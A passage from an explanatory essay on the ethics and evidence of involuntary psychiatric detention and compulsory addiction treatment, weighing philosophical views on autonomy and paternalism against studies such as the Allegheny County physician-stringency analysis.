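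Jaworska replies that valuing something doesn't require a sense of one's whole life. People value a thing, rather than merely wanting it, when they think it would be a mistake to stop caring about it and when their self-respect depends on living up to it. Someone who can't remember last week may still value things in this way. One of her examples is a man with Alzheimer's disease who took pride in helping with a psychologist's research and thought the day center's games beneath him. She also thinks autonomy lies mainly in setting the principles one lives by, and much less in working out how to follow them, which other people can help with.

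Respect for a person can still justify overruling them. A woman with dementia may badly want a new truck without realizing that buying it would use up money she means to leave to her grandchildren. Her family should first try to persuade her not to buy it. If they can't, and the purchase would undermine something she values, stopping it respects her more than allowing it would.

In psychiatry, the difficulty is that an illness may shape a person's values as well as their desires. Someone with anorexia may think it would be a mistake to stop caring about thinness and may stake all their self-respect on being thin. Their concern with thinness would then meet both of Jaworska's marks of valuing. *Remaining True to Ourselves* raises the related objection that a person's earlier values can still count even while they value new things. This matters in a crisis because the patient may have held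 those earlier values last month and may hold them again next month.

The best response is probably that a patient's current values can matter without deciding what others should do. They give others a reason to listen and to accommodate the patient where they can, but the patient's older and more settled concerns matter too. Jaworska's view is therefore less decisive than it first appears, though it still rules out treating a patient who reasons badly about one thing as if nothing they cared about mattered.

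### Moral remainder

Even when force is justified, the patient may still have a complaint. Bernard Williams argued in *Ethical Consistency* (1965) that when two obligations conflict and someone acts on the weightier one, the other doesn't disappear. Philosophers call what is left a moral remainder. In Feinberg's famous 1978 example, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a locked cabin, eats the owner's food and burns the furniture to keep warm. The hiker is right to do this, but still infringes the owner's rights and owes compensation.

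On a psychiatric ward, staff would owe the patient an honest explanation, a chance to say what it was like, and some effort to avoid repeating it. Many patients feel wronged, though that doesn't prove that they were. *Coercion in psychiatric care* describes a study by Eriksson and Westrin in which 51% of committed patients and 38% of voluntary patients said at follow-up that they had been violated as a person during their care.

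A follower of Feinberg could say that the cabin is a poor comparison. The owner had a valid right to keep people out, but a refusal that isn't really Ruth's doesn't have that force, so no one owes her anything for overriding it. *Coercive Measures in Psychiatry*, a review of ethical arguments, found that a minority of authors want an absolute ban on medical coercion, while most accept it in certain circumstances. Some argue that coercion needn't violate a patient's autonomy or dignity. Another worry is that nurses who think they wrong a patient every time they protect one will hesitate when they shouldn't.

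There are two reasons to think the person is still owed something. First, a person's claim against being seized and held doesn't obviously depend on how well they reason, even if their authority over a medical decision does. Second, staff can be wrong about who lacks capacity. If a hospital detains 100 patients and is 90% sure that each lacks capacity, and that confidence is accurate, about ten of them have capacity and the staff don't know which ten. Even on Feinberg's account those ten have a complaint, and the staff can only be sure of giving them an explanation by giving one to all 100 patients.

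Cholbi once took a similar position. In *Suicide intervention and non–ideal Kantian theory*, he treated suicide intervention as taking place in non-ideal circumstances, where morality permits manipulation or coercion that would otherwise be unjustified. That reasoning would apply to von Herbert's case, but accepting it means admitting that the method is regrettable.

The idea of a remainder may also help staff keep thinking critically. *Moral disengagement in psychiatric inpatient care for individuals who engage in self-injury* (2026) proposes that when staff treat a protective purpose as enough to justify force, they pay less attention to whether the force was proportionate, how the patient experienced it and what gentler measure might have worked. This proposal is conceptual and does not measure how staff think, but the risk is easy to recognize.

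### Whether later thanks justify force

In the 1970s, the American psychiatrist Alan Stone suggested what he called the "thank you" theory, under which committing patients for involuntary treatment is justified if they are grateful for it after recovering. The idea is appealing because it lets patients judge the decision once they are well enough to do so.

Many involuntary patients later approve of their admission. The largest body of evidence comes from the psychiatrist Stefan Priebe and colleagues. For *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, they interviewed 1,353 involuntary patients in ten European countries three months after admission, and 62.6% approved of having been admitted. Approval was lower among patients who had received forced medication (57.7%, against 64.6% of the others). The gap remained after the researchers adjusted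 for other factors, but this doesn't prove that the medication caused the difference, since staff are more likely to use force on patients who are already strongly opposed.

Other results vary widely. In an English study also led by Priebe, researchers interviewed 778 involuntary patients in their first week. Of those they reached again after a year, only 40% thought the admission had been justified, according to *Psychiatric patients' attitudes towards being hospitalized*. A review by Katsakou and colleagues found that 33% to 81% of patients later regarded their admission as justified or their treatment as beneficial.

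Dropout makes even the best of these figures uncertain. The European study interviewed 1,353 patients, two thirds of an original sample of about 2,030. The true approval rate would be 42% if every missing patient disapproved and 75% if they all approved. Neither extreme is likely, but patients who resent a hospital have a reason to avoid its researchers. Of those interviewed, 152 were still in hospital, where they may have felt it unwise to complain.

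Some approving patients had also never objected. In the Norwegian study that reports the English findings, nearly a third of involuntary patients said after admission that they wanted to be in hospital. Stone's argument depends on people who refused and then changed their minds. *Attitudes of Nurses and Hospitalized Patients about the Rights of Psychiatric Clients* cites a 1999 survey by William Gardner and colleagues, in which 52% of patients who had at first denied needing hospital later thought they had needed it. But people can resent how they were hospitalized even if they accept that it was necessary, and Gardner's team concluded that even these patients didn't seem grateful for the experience.

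Adaptation is harder to correct for, because people tend to accept what has happened to them, and treatment may change the attitudes by which a patient later judges it. A patient who went home and got through the crisis might be just as glad that nobody intervened, so approval among detained patients alone can't show that detention was the better choice. Disapproval isn't conclusive either, since some people who resent an admission may be alive because of it.

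Even sincere and lasting approval comes too late to do what Stone wanted. Ruth's doctors have to decide tonight, and they can't tell from an approval rate of 63% whether she will later approve. A self-binding directive, which a person writes while well, at least comes before the crisis. As Arneson explains, Feinberg can't count later approval as consent either, because voluntariness concerns the choice at the time the person makes it. Many older people regret having taken up smoking, but that doesn't make a young smoker's choice involuntary. Cholbi treats later or hypothetical consent as secondary to the reasons the person has at the time. The survey findings seem to belong in that secondary role, as some evidence that many detained patients had good reason, by their own standards, to accept help, but not as permission to treat any particular patient.

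### What each view implies for Ruth

All four views allow the hospital to keep Ruth tonight, but they differ on how long it can keep her and how staff should treat her. Feinberg would let the staff hold her while her judgment remains substantially impaired. If she recovered her judgment and a panel found her choice voluntary, the staff would have to let her go, whatever they thought of her plans. Until then, he thinks holding her does her no wrong that the staff would need to make up for.

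A Kantian like Velleman would not agree that Ruth is worthless, however often she said it, and would owe her reasons she could in principle accept. Cholbi would look at what she cares about. She wants her family to be all right, so if her death would devastate them, stopping her serves her own goal. In a post for the Blog of the APA, *From Paternalism to Suicide Prevention* (2025), he adds three conditions. Ruth must be likely to attempt suicide, force must work better than help she would agree to, and it must make her life as a whole better. He believes that much suicide prevention fails to meet at least one of these conditions.

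Jaworska's view matters most for Ruth's smaller requests. Ruth's concern for her son is something she values, and her mistaken belief about recovery is no reason to ignore it. The staff should ask her who should tell him, and try hard to keep her safe without holding her down. If they do restrain her, anyone who believes in a moral remainder will want them to come back the next day, explain why they did it and listen to what she says, even if she thanks them.

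## Suicidal crisis and involuntary hospitalization

Holding Ruth in hospital for five more days is a bigger step than keeping her there tonight, and only evidence can show whether it would make her safer. The evidence also matters morally, because Cholbi's conditions allow force only where it works better than help she would accept. American doctors order an estimated 1.2 million involuntary hospitalizations a year, according to *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025). The study is the most careful attempt so far to find out whether these hospitalizations prevent deaths, and it suggests that they increase the risk of death for many patients.

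### Why detention seems likely to save lives

The main argument for detaining people in a suicidal crisis is that the danger may pass quickly. In 2009 the Austrian psychiatrist Eberhard Deisenhammer and colleagues published interviews with 82 patients who had just survived an attempt. Nearly half said that ten minutes or less had passed between the first thought of suicide in that crisis and the attempt. Emanuel and colleagues go too far when they cite this work for the claim that most suicides follow very brief premeditation. The patients had all survived, and people who plan for longer may be more likely to die.

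Many people in a crisis are also ambivalent. In 2005 Gregg Henriques and colleagues reported how 393 people had felt about surviving a suicide attempt. Just over a third were glad to be alive, others had mixed feelings, and the smallest group, about a fifth, wished they had died. People in that group were more likely to die by suicide later, so some people do have a lasting wish to die.

Most people who survive an attempt don't go on to die by suicide. In 2014 Robert Carroll and colleagues pooled studies of people treated in hospital for self-harm, and estimated that 1.6% died by suicide within a year and 3.9% within five years. A Finnish study followed about 100 patients for 37 years after an attempt, and 13% died by suicide. In 1978 Richard Seiden reported that, of 515 people stopped from attempting suicide at a California landmark, about 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes.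 People in all these groups remain at much higher risk of suicide than the general population, but the figures are evidence against the idea that stopping someone only postpones their suicide.

However, the evidence on survivors supports interrupting an attempt more than it supports a hospital stay, because most survivors were never detained. *Variation between hospitals in inpatient admission practices for self-harm patients* (Carroll, Corcoran and colleagues, 2016) covered 43,595 people who came to Irish hospitals after self-harm, and only 9.3% went straight to a psychiatric bed. If the worst danger lasts an hour, a friend who stays with the person for that hour might help as much as a five-day hold.

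A hospital can provide constant supervision and medication, which a friend can't. But a patient can also lose their job or home because of a hospital stay, or decide never to tell a doctor about suicidal thoughts again.

### Why comparing detained and released patients misleads

Comparing patients whom doctors detained with patients whom they released can make detention look deadly even when it saves lives, because doctors try to detain the people in most danger. Suppose that 1,000 high-risk patients would each have a 4% chance of dying if released, and that detention halves that risk. Another 1,000 patients each have a 1% chance of dying, and doctors send them home. Detention saves 20 lives, but 20 of the detained patients still die, compared with 10 of the released ones.

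Researchers can adjust for differences that appear in medical records, such as age and diagnosis, but not for what a doctor noticed in person, such as a flat voice or a plan the patient let slip.

A randomized trial would avoid the problem, but it would mean releasing some people whom doctors consider dangerous. *Taking an Evidence-Based Approach to Involuntary Psychiatric Hospitalization* discusses the ethical and practical limits of such trials and calls for systematic data collection instead. Carroll and colleagues describe a single trial of hospital admission after self-harm, which used ordinary medical beds and included only low-risk patients with no clinical need for admission. The trial was far too small to show whether admission helped or hurt.

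The high suicide rate after discharge also needs careful interpretation. In 2017 Daniel Chung and colleagues pooled 100 studies of psychiatric patients who had left hospital. In the first three months, patients died by suicide at a rate of 1,132 per 100,000 person-years, or nearly three deaths per 1,000 patients over those months. National Elf Service's *Life after leaving hospital*, a summary of a large Danish cohort, also reports that the risks of suicide and self-harm were highest in the three months after discharge.

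Hospitals may contribute to these deaths by discharging people too early or leaving them worse off. But people enter psychiatric hospitals because they are already in danger, and many are still ill when they leave. HealthDay's *Most first time psych hospitalizations followed by readmission or long term treatment* covers another Danish follow-up, in which 5.9% of patients died after a first admission, a third of them by suicide. One of the researchers, Nordgaard, considered admission itself a serious warning sign. If so, the high death rate is a reason to look after people once they leave, but it is weak evidence about whether they should have been admitted.

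### The Allegheny County study

Emanuel and colleagues used the fact that some doctors detain far more patients than others. Their data come from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. A relative or neighbor who is worried about someone there can call a public hotline to request an evaluation, and if an official approves it, police take that person to an emergency department. A doctor then has two hours to decide whether the person is dangerous to themselves or others because of mental illness. The doctor alone can hold the person for up to five days, and a longer stay requires a court's approval.

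The study covers 16,630 people aged 18 to 64 whom physicians evaluated for the first time between June 2014 and the end of 2023. The 424 physicians detained 78% of them. Each physician who finishes with a patient takes the most urgent case on the waiting list, so which physician a patient sees within a given shift is close to random. The researchers left out repeat patients because hospitals sometimes send them back to a doctor who knows them. The researchers also left out children and older people, who may need a specialist and often have relatives involved in the decision.

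Strict physicians, at the 95th percentile, detained 93% of their patients, while lenient ones, at the 5th percentile, detained 64%. If each group saw 1,000 similar patients, the strict physicians would detain 930 and the lenient ones 640. Because the patients were similar, a difference in deaths should come from the 290 extra detentions. Three more deaths among the strict physicians' patients would therefore mean about ten extra deaths for every 1,000 additional people detained.

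Economists call this an instrumental-variable method. The instrument is the physician's general tendency to detain, which affects whether a patient is detained but should have no other connection with what happens to them. The actual calculation follows the same logic as the example, but it uses all the physicians' rates and compares only patients who came to the same hospital on similar shifts. The round numbers in the example are close to the real ones.

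The 290 people in the example are judgment-call patients, whom some physicians would detain and others would release. Emanuel and colleagues estimate that 43% of evaluated patients are in this group. It's impossible to tell which patients these are, because each saw only one physician and nobody knows what another would have done.

Among judgment-call patients, the researchers estimate that 11 in every 1,000 would die by suicide or overdose within three months if released, and 21 in every 1,000 if detained, a difference of ten extra deaths per 1,000. The published standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 18 extra deaths per 1,000, so the data are compatible with a small or very large harm.

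Detention didn't seem to protect other people either. Among judgment-call patients, the share charged with a violent crime within three months rose with detention from 33 to 59 per 1,000 (confidence interval for the increase: about 4 to 48). A charge isn't proof of a crime, but the bias one might expect would make detention look safer, since police may arrest someone for making threats if no hospital takes them.

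After a year, the estimated increase in deaths had grown to 24 per 1,000, with an interval of roughly 4 to 44, so the extra deaths were not simply ones that would have happened a little later anyway.

The outcome combines suicides with accidental overdoses, so we don't know how many of the extra deaths were suicides. A patient who stops using drugs in hospital loses tolerance and is more likely to die if they start again. Detention could therefore cause more deaths without making anyone more suicidal. Emanuel and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because the effect built up over months and was statistically significant among patients with no diagnosed substance use disorder. But they had diagnoses only for people on Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) or with county-paid claims, and many people who use drugs have never been diagnosed.

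### What detention may disrupt

Over half of the patients had a job at some point in the previous year. Detained patients rarely get a chance to call work beforehand, and an employer may treat several days of unexplained absence as quitting. In the quarter after the evaluation, detention reduced judgment-call patients' earnings by an estimated $1,128 (confidence interval roughly $160 to $2,090), or about 19% of what employed patients had been earning per quarter.

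Detention may also have caused some patients to lose their housing. Among people who had not stayed in a homeless shelter in the previous year, it raised shelter use in the first month by 1.5 percentage points, from a base of 1.2%. The confidence interval just includes zero, so this result is only suggestive.

These losses could push someone already struggling closer to suicide, but they don't explain the deaths very well. Emanuel and colleagues found no significant loss of earnings among people held for five days or less, yet deaths in that group rose by about as much as in the whole sample. Something else must be involved for those patients, such as the experience of force itself, damaged trust in doctors or a broken relationship with the relative who made the call. County records can't measure any of these directly.

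The researchers also tried to find out whether the evaluation itself was harmful. Hotline officials also varied in how often they approved requests, from 73% to 95%, so the same method could estimate the effect of being brought in. They found no significant effect on deaths, but the confidence interval runs from about 23 fewer deaths per 1,000 to 35 more. A relative deciding whether to call for an evaluation therefore can't tell from this result whether it would help or harm the person.

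Nearly all the released patients got a referral to voluntary outpatient care, so the study compares being detained with being sent home with a referral. Detained patients were no more likely than released patients to be using outpatient care three months later, although this estimate is also imprecise.

### Patients whom every physician would detain

The study can't measure how detention affects the clearest cases, because every physician detains these patients and there are no similar released patients to compare them with. Physicians detained 78% of the people they evaluated, and only 43% were judgment calls, so any physician would have detained at least about a third. Someone who has just survived a serious attempt and intends to try again tonight is likely to be in this group.

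A comparison of all detained patients with all released ones found no significant difference in deaths. As Emanuel and colleagues point out, this could mean that detention protects the clearest cases but harms patients whom some doctors would detain and others would release. It could also mean that the comparison is confounded by differences between the two groups.

Judgment-call patients in Pittsburgh may also differ from those elsewhere. In 2012, two years before the data begin, a man whom doctors had previously detained opened fire at the city's main psychiatric hospital. Hospital administrators told the researchers that physicians often feel pressure from the community to detain people. In a place that detains far fewer people, the judgment-call patients would probably be in greater danger, and hospitalization might help them more.

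Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy write in *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) for "A Danger to Self and Others"* that it would be wrong to conclude that all involuntary hospitalizations do more harm than good. But they conclude that Allegheny County overuses them, which follows if the estimates are right.

The main figures haven't changed since July 2025. The researchers' October summary, Liberty Street Economics' *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), repeats them. Emanuel's November CV lists the paper as submitted to the *American Economic Review*, and the paper is on the program for the American Economic Association's *Mental Health Care and Its Impacts* (2026), a January conference session.

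### deBoer's objections

The writer Freddie deBoer, who credits forced treatment with saving his life, demands a retraction of the study in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*. In *Q&A with Pim Welle on the New York Fed Staff Report*, the psychiatrist Awais Aftab puts the criticisms to Welle, a co-author of the study and chief data scientist at the county's human services department, and gives his replies.

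As Welle says, the instrumental-variable estimate compares judgment-call patients who were detained with judgment-call patients who weren't. A simple comparison of detained and released patients could mislead because the detained patients were sicker to begin with. About 45% of them had a serious mental illness, against 29% of released patients and 35% of judgment-call patients (among those whose diagnoses the researchers could see). deBoer objects on these grounds, comparing the result to giving antibiotics to people with severe infections and then noticing that people with colds recover sooner. That would be a good criticism of the simple comparison, which the instrumental-variable method is designed to avoid.

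deBoer also doubts that assignment was random. Strict doctors might get harder cases, or a doctor might time a lunch break to avoid someone. A reader who works nights in another emergency department commented that doctors there choose which psychiatric patients to see. Welle replies that the study needs randomness only within a shift, and that the researchers tested for it. Patients' recorded characteristics, including age, earlier emergency visits and whether they had attempted suicide, helped predict who was detained but not how strict a doctor they saw. This is fairly strong evidence, though a triage nurse may notice things that nobody records.

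Everyone in the study had already alarmed somebody, which limits whom the results apply to. Studying such an unusual group can also create false correlations, but the comparison between strict and lenient doctors is still fair, because the selection happened before patients met a doctor and so affected both doctors' patients alike.

The method also assumes that a stricter doctor would generally detain anyone a more lenient doctor would. deBoer points out that one doctor may worry more about suicidal thoughts and another about aggression. Welle says that doctors' tendencies were highly correlated across different kinds of patients, but the appendix shows only a modest positive correlation between how often doctors detained people who had attempted suicide and how often they detained everyone else. Most doctors saw few patients of either kind, so noise probably explains some of this weakness.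 A better answer to deBoer's objection is that the estimated increase in deaths rose to 15 per 1,000 when the researchers measured strictness separately for the two groups.

deBoer's best objection is that doctors affect patients in other ways than by detaining them. A lenient doctor might also be a better listener, or know a good outpatient clinic. Different doctors take over once a patient reaches the ward, so this matters less for detained patients, but released patients talk only to the emergency doctor. The interview doesn't address it. Emanuel and colleagues concede that nobody can test this assumption fully, and say that even if it fails, their results still show the effect of being assigned to a stricter doctor. If so, patients of stricter doctors died more often, but detention might not be the reason.

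He also has a good point about rare outcomes. Only roughly 15 of the 3,721 released patients (about 0.4%) died by suicide or overdose within three months. Welle answers that the result wouldn't be statistically significant if the sample were too small. This doesn't fully answer him, because when an outcome is rare, the estimates that reach significance tend to be too large. The researchers' alternative calculations gave between 5 and 16 extra deaths per 1,000 at three months, and the three lowest estimates were not significant. None showed that detention reduced deaths. It seems reasonable to be somewhat confident that detention harmed these patients on average, but much less confident that it doubled their risk.

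deBoer misunderstands who the judgment-call patients are, describing them as people about whom two doctors had actually disagreed. But he is right that some readers have applied the study too widely. He complains about the headline of Psychiatry at the Margins' *Groundbreaking Analysis Upends Our Understanding of Psychiatric Holds*, an earlier post by Aftab, because the study covers only people in the gray area. He also fears that city councils will ignore this limit when they change policies that affect far more people.

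### Evidence from Denmark, Ireland and American veterans

A Danish study used a different instrument, how busy the hospital was. *Psychiatric hospital admission and later crime, mental health, and labor market outcomes* (Landersø and Fallesen, 2020) followed 24,277 adults who first contacted a psychiatric hospital between 1999 and 2001. The hospitals admitted 30% of them, for an average of 39 days. People who arrived after the quietest possible week were about 17 percentage points more likely to be admitted than those who arrived after the year's busiest week. Patients don't time their crises by how many other people came in that week, so this too resembles a lottery.

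A working-paper version of Fallesen and Landersø's *Psychiatric Hospital Admission and Later Mental Health, Crime, and Labor Market Outcomes* reports that admission substantially reduced self-harm in the short run. This is weak evidence, because the abstract gives no figures and the abstract of the published version doesn't mention self-harm. In the published version, admitted patients went on to commit more crimes than others in a simple comparison, but fewer once the researchers used the instrument, which shows how misleading the simple comparison can be. The reduction seems to have come largely from patients being on a ward, because it was no longer significant when the researchers counted from discharge.

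Admission also lowered Danish patients' chance of having a job three years later by about 20 percentage points. The researchers think this is mostly because a psychiatric admission helps people qualify for disability benefits. This differs from losing a job through unexplained absence, and some patients may have welcomed it. The instrument also only just meets the usual statistical standard for strength.

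In Ireland, Carroll and colleagues compared hospitals that often admitted self-harm patients to psychiatric beds with hospitals that seldom did. They estimated that psychiatric admission raised the chance of another hospital visit for self-harm within a year by 12.1 percentage points (confidence interval 4.6 to 19.5). This appears to support the Pittsburgh result, but the two groups' admission rates differed by less than ten percentage points. Because that gap is so small, slight differences between the groups' patients could distort the estimate, and the researchers warn that it may be unreliable.

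The most useful evidence about different kinds of patients comes from a 2024 study in *JAMA Psychiatry*. Eric Ross and colleagues analyzed 196,610 American veterans who came to veterans' emergency departments or urgent care with suicidal thoughts or after a suicide attempt. Doctors admitted 71.5% of them. After adjusting for many recorded characteristics, the researchers estimated that 11.9% would attempt suicide within a year if admitted and 12.0% if not.

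Results for different groups of patients varied widely around that average. Among people who had attempted suicide within the past day, admission was associated with roughly 7 to 10 fewer later attempts per 100 patients, depending on their diagnosis. Admission made no clear difference for most patients who had suicidal thoughts without a recent attempt, or whose attempt was two to seven days old. Overall, the researchers estimated that admission lowered the risk for 28% of patients and raised it for 24%.

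Ross and colleagues had no instrumental variable, so their results depend on the medical records including whatever led doctors to admit one patient and not another. The benefit of admission just after a suicide attempt is still fairly credible, because doctors presumably admit the patients who worry them most, which would tend to make admission look worse than it is.

### How all of these findings could be true

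The studies answer different questions, as the table shows.

| Study | Patients | Kind of admission | Outcome | Effect of admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emanuel and colleagues | Judgment-call patients at their first evaluation | Involuntary, usually five days or less | Death by suicide or overdose | Increase |
| Fallesen and Landersø | People whose admission depended on how busy the hospital was | Psychiatric admissions in general, 39 days on average | Self-harm | Decrease in the short run |
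| Carroll and colleagues | People who came to hospital after self-harm | Psychiatric admissions in general | Repeat self-harm within a year | Increase, but possibly unreliable |
| Ross and colleagues | Veterans with suicidal thoughts or a recent attempt | Psychiatric admissions in general | Suicide attempt within a year | Decrease within a day of an attempt, no clear average effect |

Timing may be part of the explanation, because a ward can protect people while they are on it, and the harm from lost work, lost housing or lost trust comes later. A Danish patient who stayed for 39 days spent much of the first three months under supervision. But most detained patients in Pittsburgh had no extension beyond five days, so a three-month count of deaths mainly covers the time after they left.

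The alternative to admission was different too. Danish outpatient care at the time involved about one contact a month and ended if the patient missed appointments. Landersø and Fallesen considered it closer to no treatment than to hospital treatment. Patients who didn't get a bed were about 20 percentage points more likely to contact a hospital again within a week, which suggests that many still wanted help. Admission should do more good for someone who wants it and has nowhere else to get help than for someone who would rather be at home and has a referral.

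Coercion itself may affect how patients fare. Emanuel and colleagues cite research in which patients who felt coerced into hospital were more likely to attempt suicide after discharge, although people who feel coerced may differ from other patients in many ways. The other three studies do not separate voluntary from involuntary admissions, so their results could mostly reflect people who agreed to be admitted.

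The patients' level of danger probably matters most. Judgment-call patients are by definition not the clearest cases, and Ross and colleagues found the greatest benefit among people who had attempted suicide within the past day. Doctors would do best to detain people in that group and be much more reluctant with everyone else, although they can't reliably predict from a person's signs who will die by suicide. Some of the disagreement may also be error, since the Danish and Irish results on self-harm are both weak.

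Ruth falls between these groups. She hasn't made an attempt, but she has said she intends to end her life tonight, and probably every physician in Pittsburgh would detain her. So neither the estimate of ten extra deaths per 1,000 nor the clearest evidence of benefit applies to her. The case for keeping her tonight is mostly that her crisis may be brief and death is irreversible. That case weakens with each day she stays, as the worst danger passes and the harm to the rest of her life grows.

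Finding that judgment-call patients lack capacity wouldn't be enough to justify detaining them. It would remove the objection that detention overrides a sound choice, but paternalism also has to benefit the person. If the Pittsburgh estimates are right, detaining these patients makes them more likely to die on average, and it doesn't protect anyone else. A doctor who cared only about their survival would let most of them go home with an offer of help, which is also what respecting their wishes would require.

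## Severe addiction and compulsory treatment

The worst of a suicidal crisis may pass within days, but an addiction can last for years, and the person's wishes may reverse many times. Owen, a hypothetical man dependent on heroin, tells his sister at breakfast that he wants treatment. By evening he is in withdrawal, says he never meant it, and goes out to buy heroin. If his sister could have him locked in a treatment center for three months, it isn't obvious whether she would be overriding his choice or helping him keep to it.

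### Whether addiction removes choice

The philosopher Louis Charland thought that addiction takes away the ability to choose, at least when the choice is about the drug itself. His paper *Cynthia's Dilemma* (2002) is about trials in which doctors prescribe heroin to people who are dependent on it. Charland doubted that these people could give the informed consent such trials need. If being addicted to heroin means being unable to refuse it, then accepting an offer of heroin isn't much of a decision. He also argued that a person can fully understand a trial and still lack the capacity to consent, because the addiction has changed what they value.

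Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu replied in 2006 that the desire for heroin is a strong but ordinary appetite. A hungry person who accepts a meal isn't incompetent, however badly they want it. Foddy and Savulescu added that people are likely to be sober when they volunteer for a trial.

The psychologist Gene Heyman went further in *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009). He argued that people with addictions respond to incentives much as everyone else does, and that most eventually quit, often without treatment, when jobs or family give them reason to. Surveys support his claim about quitting. In 2011 Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues estimated from a large American survey that half of people who become dependent on cocaine are no longer dependent about five years later, and that for alcohol this takes about 14 years. Lee Robins found that only about 12% of American soldiers who had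 been addicted to narcotics in Vietnam became addicted again within three years of coming home.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that addiction makes a drug irresistible. But household surveys miss people who are in prison, homeless or dead, and the soldiers had left the place where they used drugs. Heyman's evidence is therefore weakest for the people compulsory treatment laws are meant to reach, those who have kept using despite losing almost everything.

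Neil Levy's *Autonomy and Addiction* (2006) takes a middle position. Levy agrees that people with addictions choose to use drugs, and thinks they often judge at that moment that using is the best thing to do. But the judgment doesn't last. They resolve to stop, change their minds when craving comes, and regret it afterwards, so they can't carry out any plan that depends on sticking to their earlier decision.

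The psychiatrist George Ainslie's work on discounting shows how a person can sincerely plan to stay sober and later prefer to use, even if the urge isn't irresistible. In his model, a reward worth A that is D days away has a present value of A / (1 + kD), where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1, heroin is worth 40 to Owen, and being sober for his daughter's visit four days later is worth 100. Ten days before the heroin is available, he values it at 40/11, or 3.6, and the visit at 100/15, or 6.7, so he sincerely plans to stay sober. Once the heroin is available, he values it at 40 and the visit at 100/5, or 20, so he now prefers the heroin even though neither reward has changed.

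Levy's account seems the most plausible of the three. It explains why incentives often work on people with addictions, and why someone can make a sincere promise and break it the same day. But it doesn't show which of Owen's two preferences is really his. Levy favors the one Owen could build a life around, which is a view about what makes people autonomous, not something a clinician can measure.

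### Capacity when sober, intoxicated and in withdrawal

All three views lead to similar conclusions about someone who is heavily intoxicated. A person who can't follow an explanation or remember it for a minute lacks capacity for the time being, and the sensible response is usually to keep them safe and ask again later.

Heyman's, Charland's and Levy's views have different implications for a person in withdrawal. In withdrawal that evening, Owen might do well on each of the four abilities that clinicians test. He can explain what heroin may do to him, admit that this applies to him, and say that he would rather risk it than feel like this for another hour. Heyman's view suggests that he has capacity, although he is having a terrible night. On Charland's view, he doesn't, because his addiction determines the choice. Levy's view gives others a reason to distrust what Owen says that evening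 even if he passes the test, because he would probably have rejected it that morning.

When Owen is sober and craving little, Heyman and Levy would both let him decide. In a 2016 paper, Levy applied this view to Charland's own example, heroin trials, and concluded that people with addictions can consent to them. Deciding in a researcher's office whether to join a program is very different from deciding with the drug at hand. Charland's argument implies that Owen still couldn't be trusted to accept heroin, or presumably to refuse treatment that would take it away, but that he could probably agree to that treatment, since his addiction pushes him to refuse it. The sliding scale for capacity produces the same odd asymmetry.

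If Levy is right, a soft paternalist could justify stopping Owen tonight but would have a much harder time justifying keeping him for three months. Acute withdrawal from heroin usually eases within a week or two. If Owen is then calm and sober and says he doesn't want to stay, justifying keeping him requires either hard paternalism or an argument that he is still impaired.

### Civil commitment and treatment instead of punishment

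People often use "compulsory treatment" to refer to two different practices. In civil commitment, a court or tribunal orders treatment because a person's drug use creates a danger, even if they have not committed a crime. In a criminal case, a court can order treatment because of an offense, commonly in place of prison or ordinary probation.

Court-ordered treatment for offenders can involve less coercion than it appears to. In Scotland, a court needs the offender's consent to impose a drug treatment and testing order. By Wertheimer's test, treatment in place of a fair sentence is an offer, not a threat. Someone facing civil commitment would otherwise be free, so they have no sentence to avoid by accepting treatment. German courts, however, can send offenders to secure addiction hospitals without their consent, and usually impose a prison sentence as well.

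The distinction also affects what we can conclude from the research. A drug court, where a judge supervises treatment, might have better results than prison simply because prison is bad for people. That wouldn't be a reason to lock up somebody like Owen, who would otherwise be at home.

### What compulsory treatment achieves

Dan Werb and colleagues published the best-known review of compulsory drug treatment in 2016 and found only nine studies that met their criteria. Tomlin, Meise and colleagues summarize the results in *Mandatory substance use treatment for justice-involved persons in Germany* (2024). Three studies found that compulsory treatment made no difference to drug use compared with a control group. Two had good results, and two found more reoffending. The other two had ambiguous results and no control group. The programs ranged from a few weeks on a ward to drug detention camps,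 so averaging their results wouldn't mean much.

Tomlin and colleagues then reviewed 36 studies of the German hospitals, where patients stay for three and a half years on average. About 47% of patients failed to complete treatment, 45% completed it, and the rest were still there or had died. Around half used drugs or alcohol during treatment. In the seven studies with official records of reconviction after discharge, the median rate was 41%. These figures don't show what would have happened without the hospital, but they are poor results for such a long confinement. Germany's psychiatric association has called for the treatment to become voluntary.

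The newest evidence on treatment orders outside prison is a meta-analysis by Campbell, Cowie and colleagues (2026), *Effectiveness of legally mandated non-custodial drug and alcohol treatment orders*. It covers 11 studies with 4,643 people, all from drug and alcohol courts, and seven of the studies were randomized trials. Depression was about as common under the orders as in the comparison groups (risk ratio 0.93, confidence interval 0.78 to 1.10). The pooled results for positive drug tests and for serious adverse events each came from only ten participants. For adverse events, the confidence interval ran from a 98% reduction to more than a sixfold increase. No study measured quality of life or general functioning. Campbell and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low and conclude that nobody can yet judge whether the orders improve health.

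In one of the trials they include, Denise Gottfredson and colleagues randomly assigned 235 offenders in Baltimore to a drug court or to ordinary processing. Fifteen years later, Brook Kearley and colleagues found that about a fifth had died, mostly from causes linked to substance use, and that the two groups' death rates didn't differ significantly. With so few people, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

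Sweden has better data on civil commitment. Its courts send about 1,000 people a year to locked institutions for up to six months. *Compulsory care of individuals with severe substance use disorders* (Scarpa, Grahn and Lundgren, 2023) reports that these patients have to stay off alcohol and drugs, but usually get no medical or psychological therapy for their addiction. The researchers followed, for an average of seven years, 25,125 adults whom social workers had assessed for substance use problems. About 1,390 of them died of causes related to alcohol or drugs. People who spent longer in compulsory care were more likely to die this way, even after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and the severity of their problems at the assessment.

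As with detained psychiatric patients, though, courts may commit the people in most danger. Scarpa and colleagues matched patients on what the assessment recorded and got the same result, but the assessment could be years old. If a man's drinking got much worse after it, he would become more likely both to enter compulsory care and to die, and the matching wouldn't account for this. The study is good evidence that Swedish compulsory care doesn't have a large protective effect, but weaker evidence that the care kills people.

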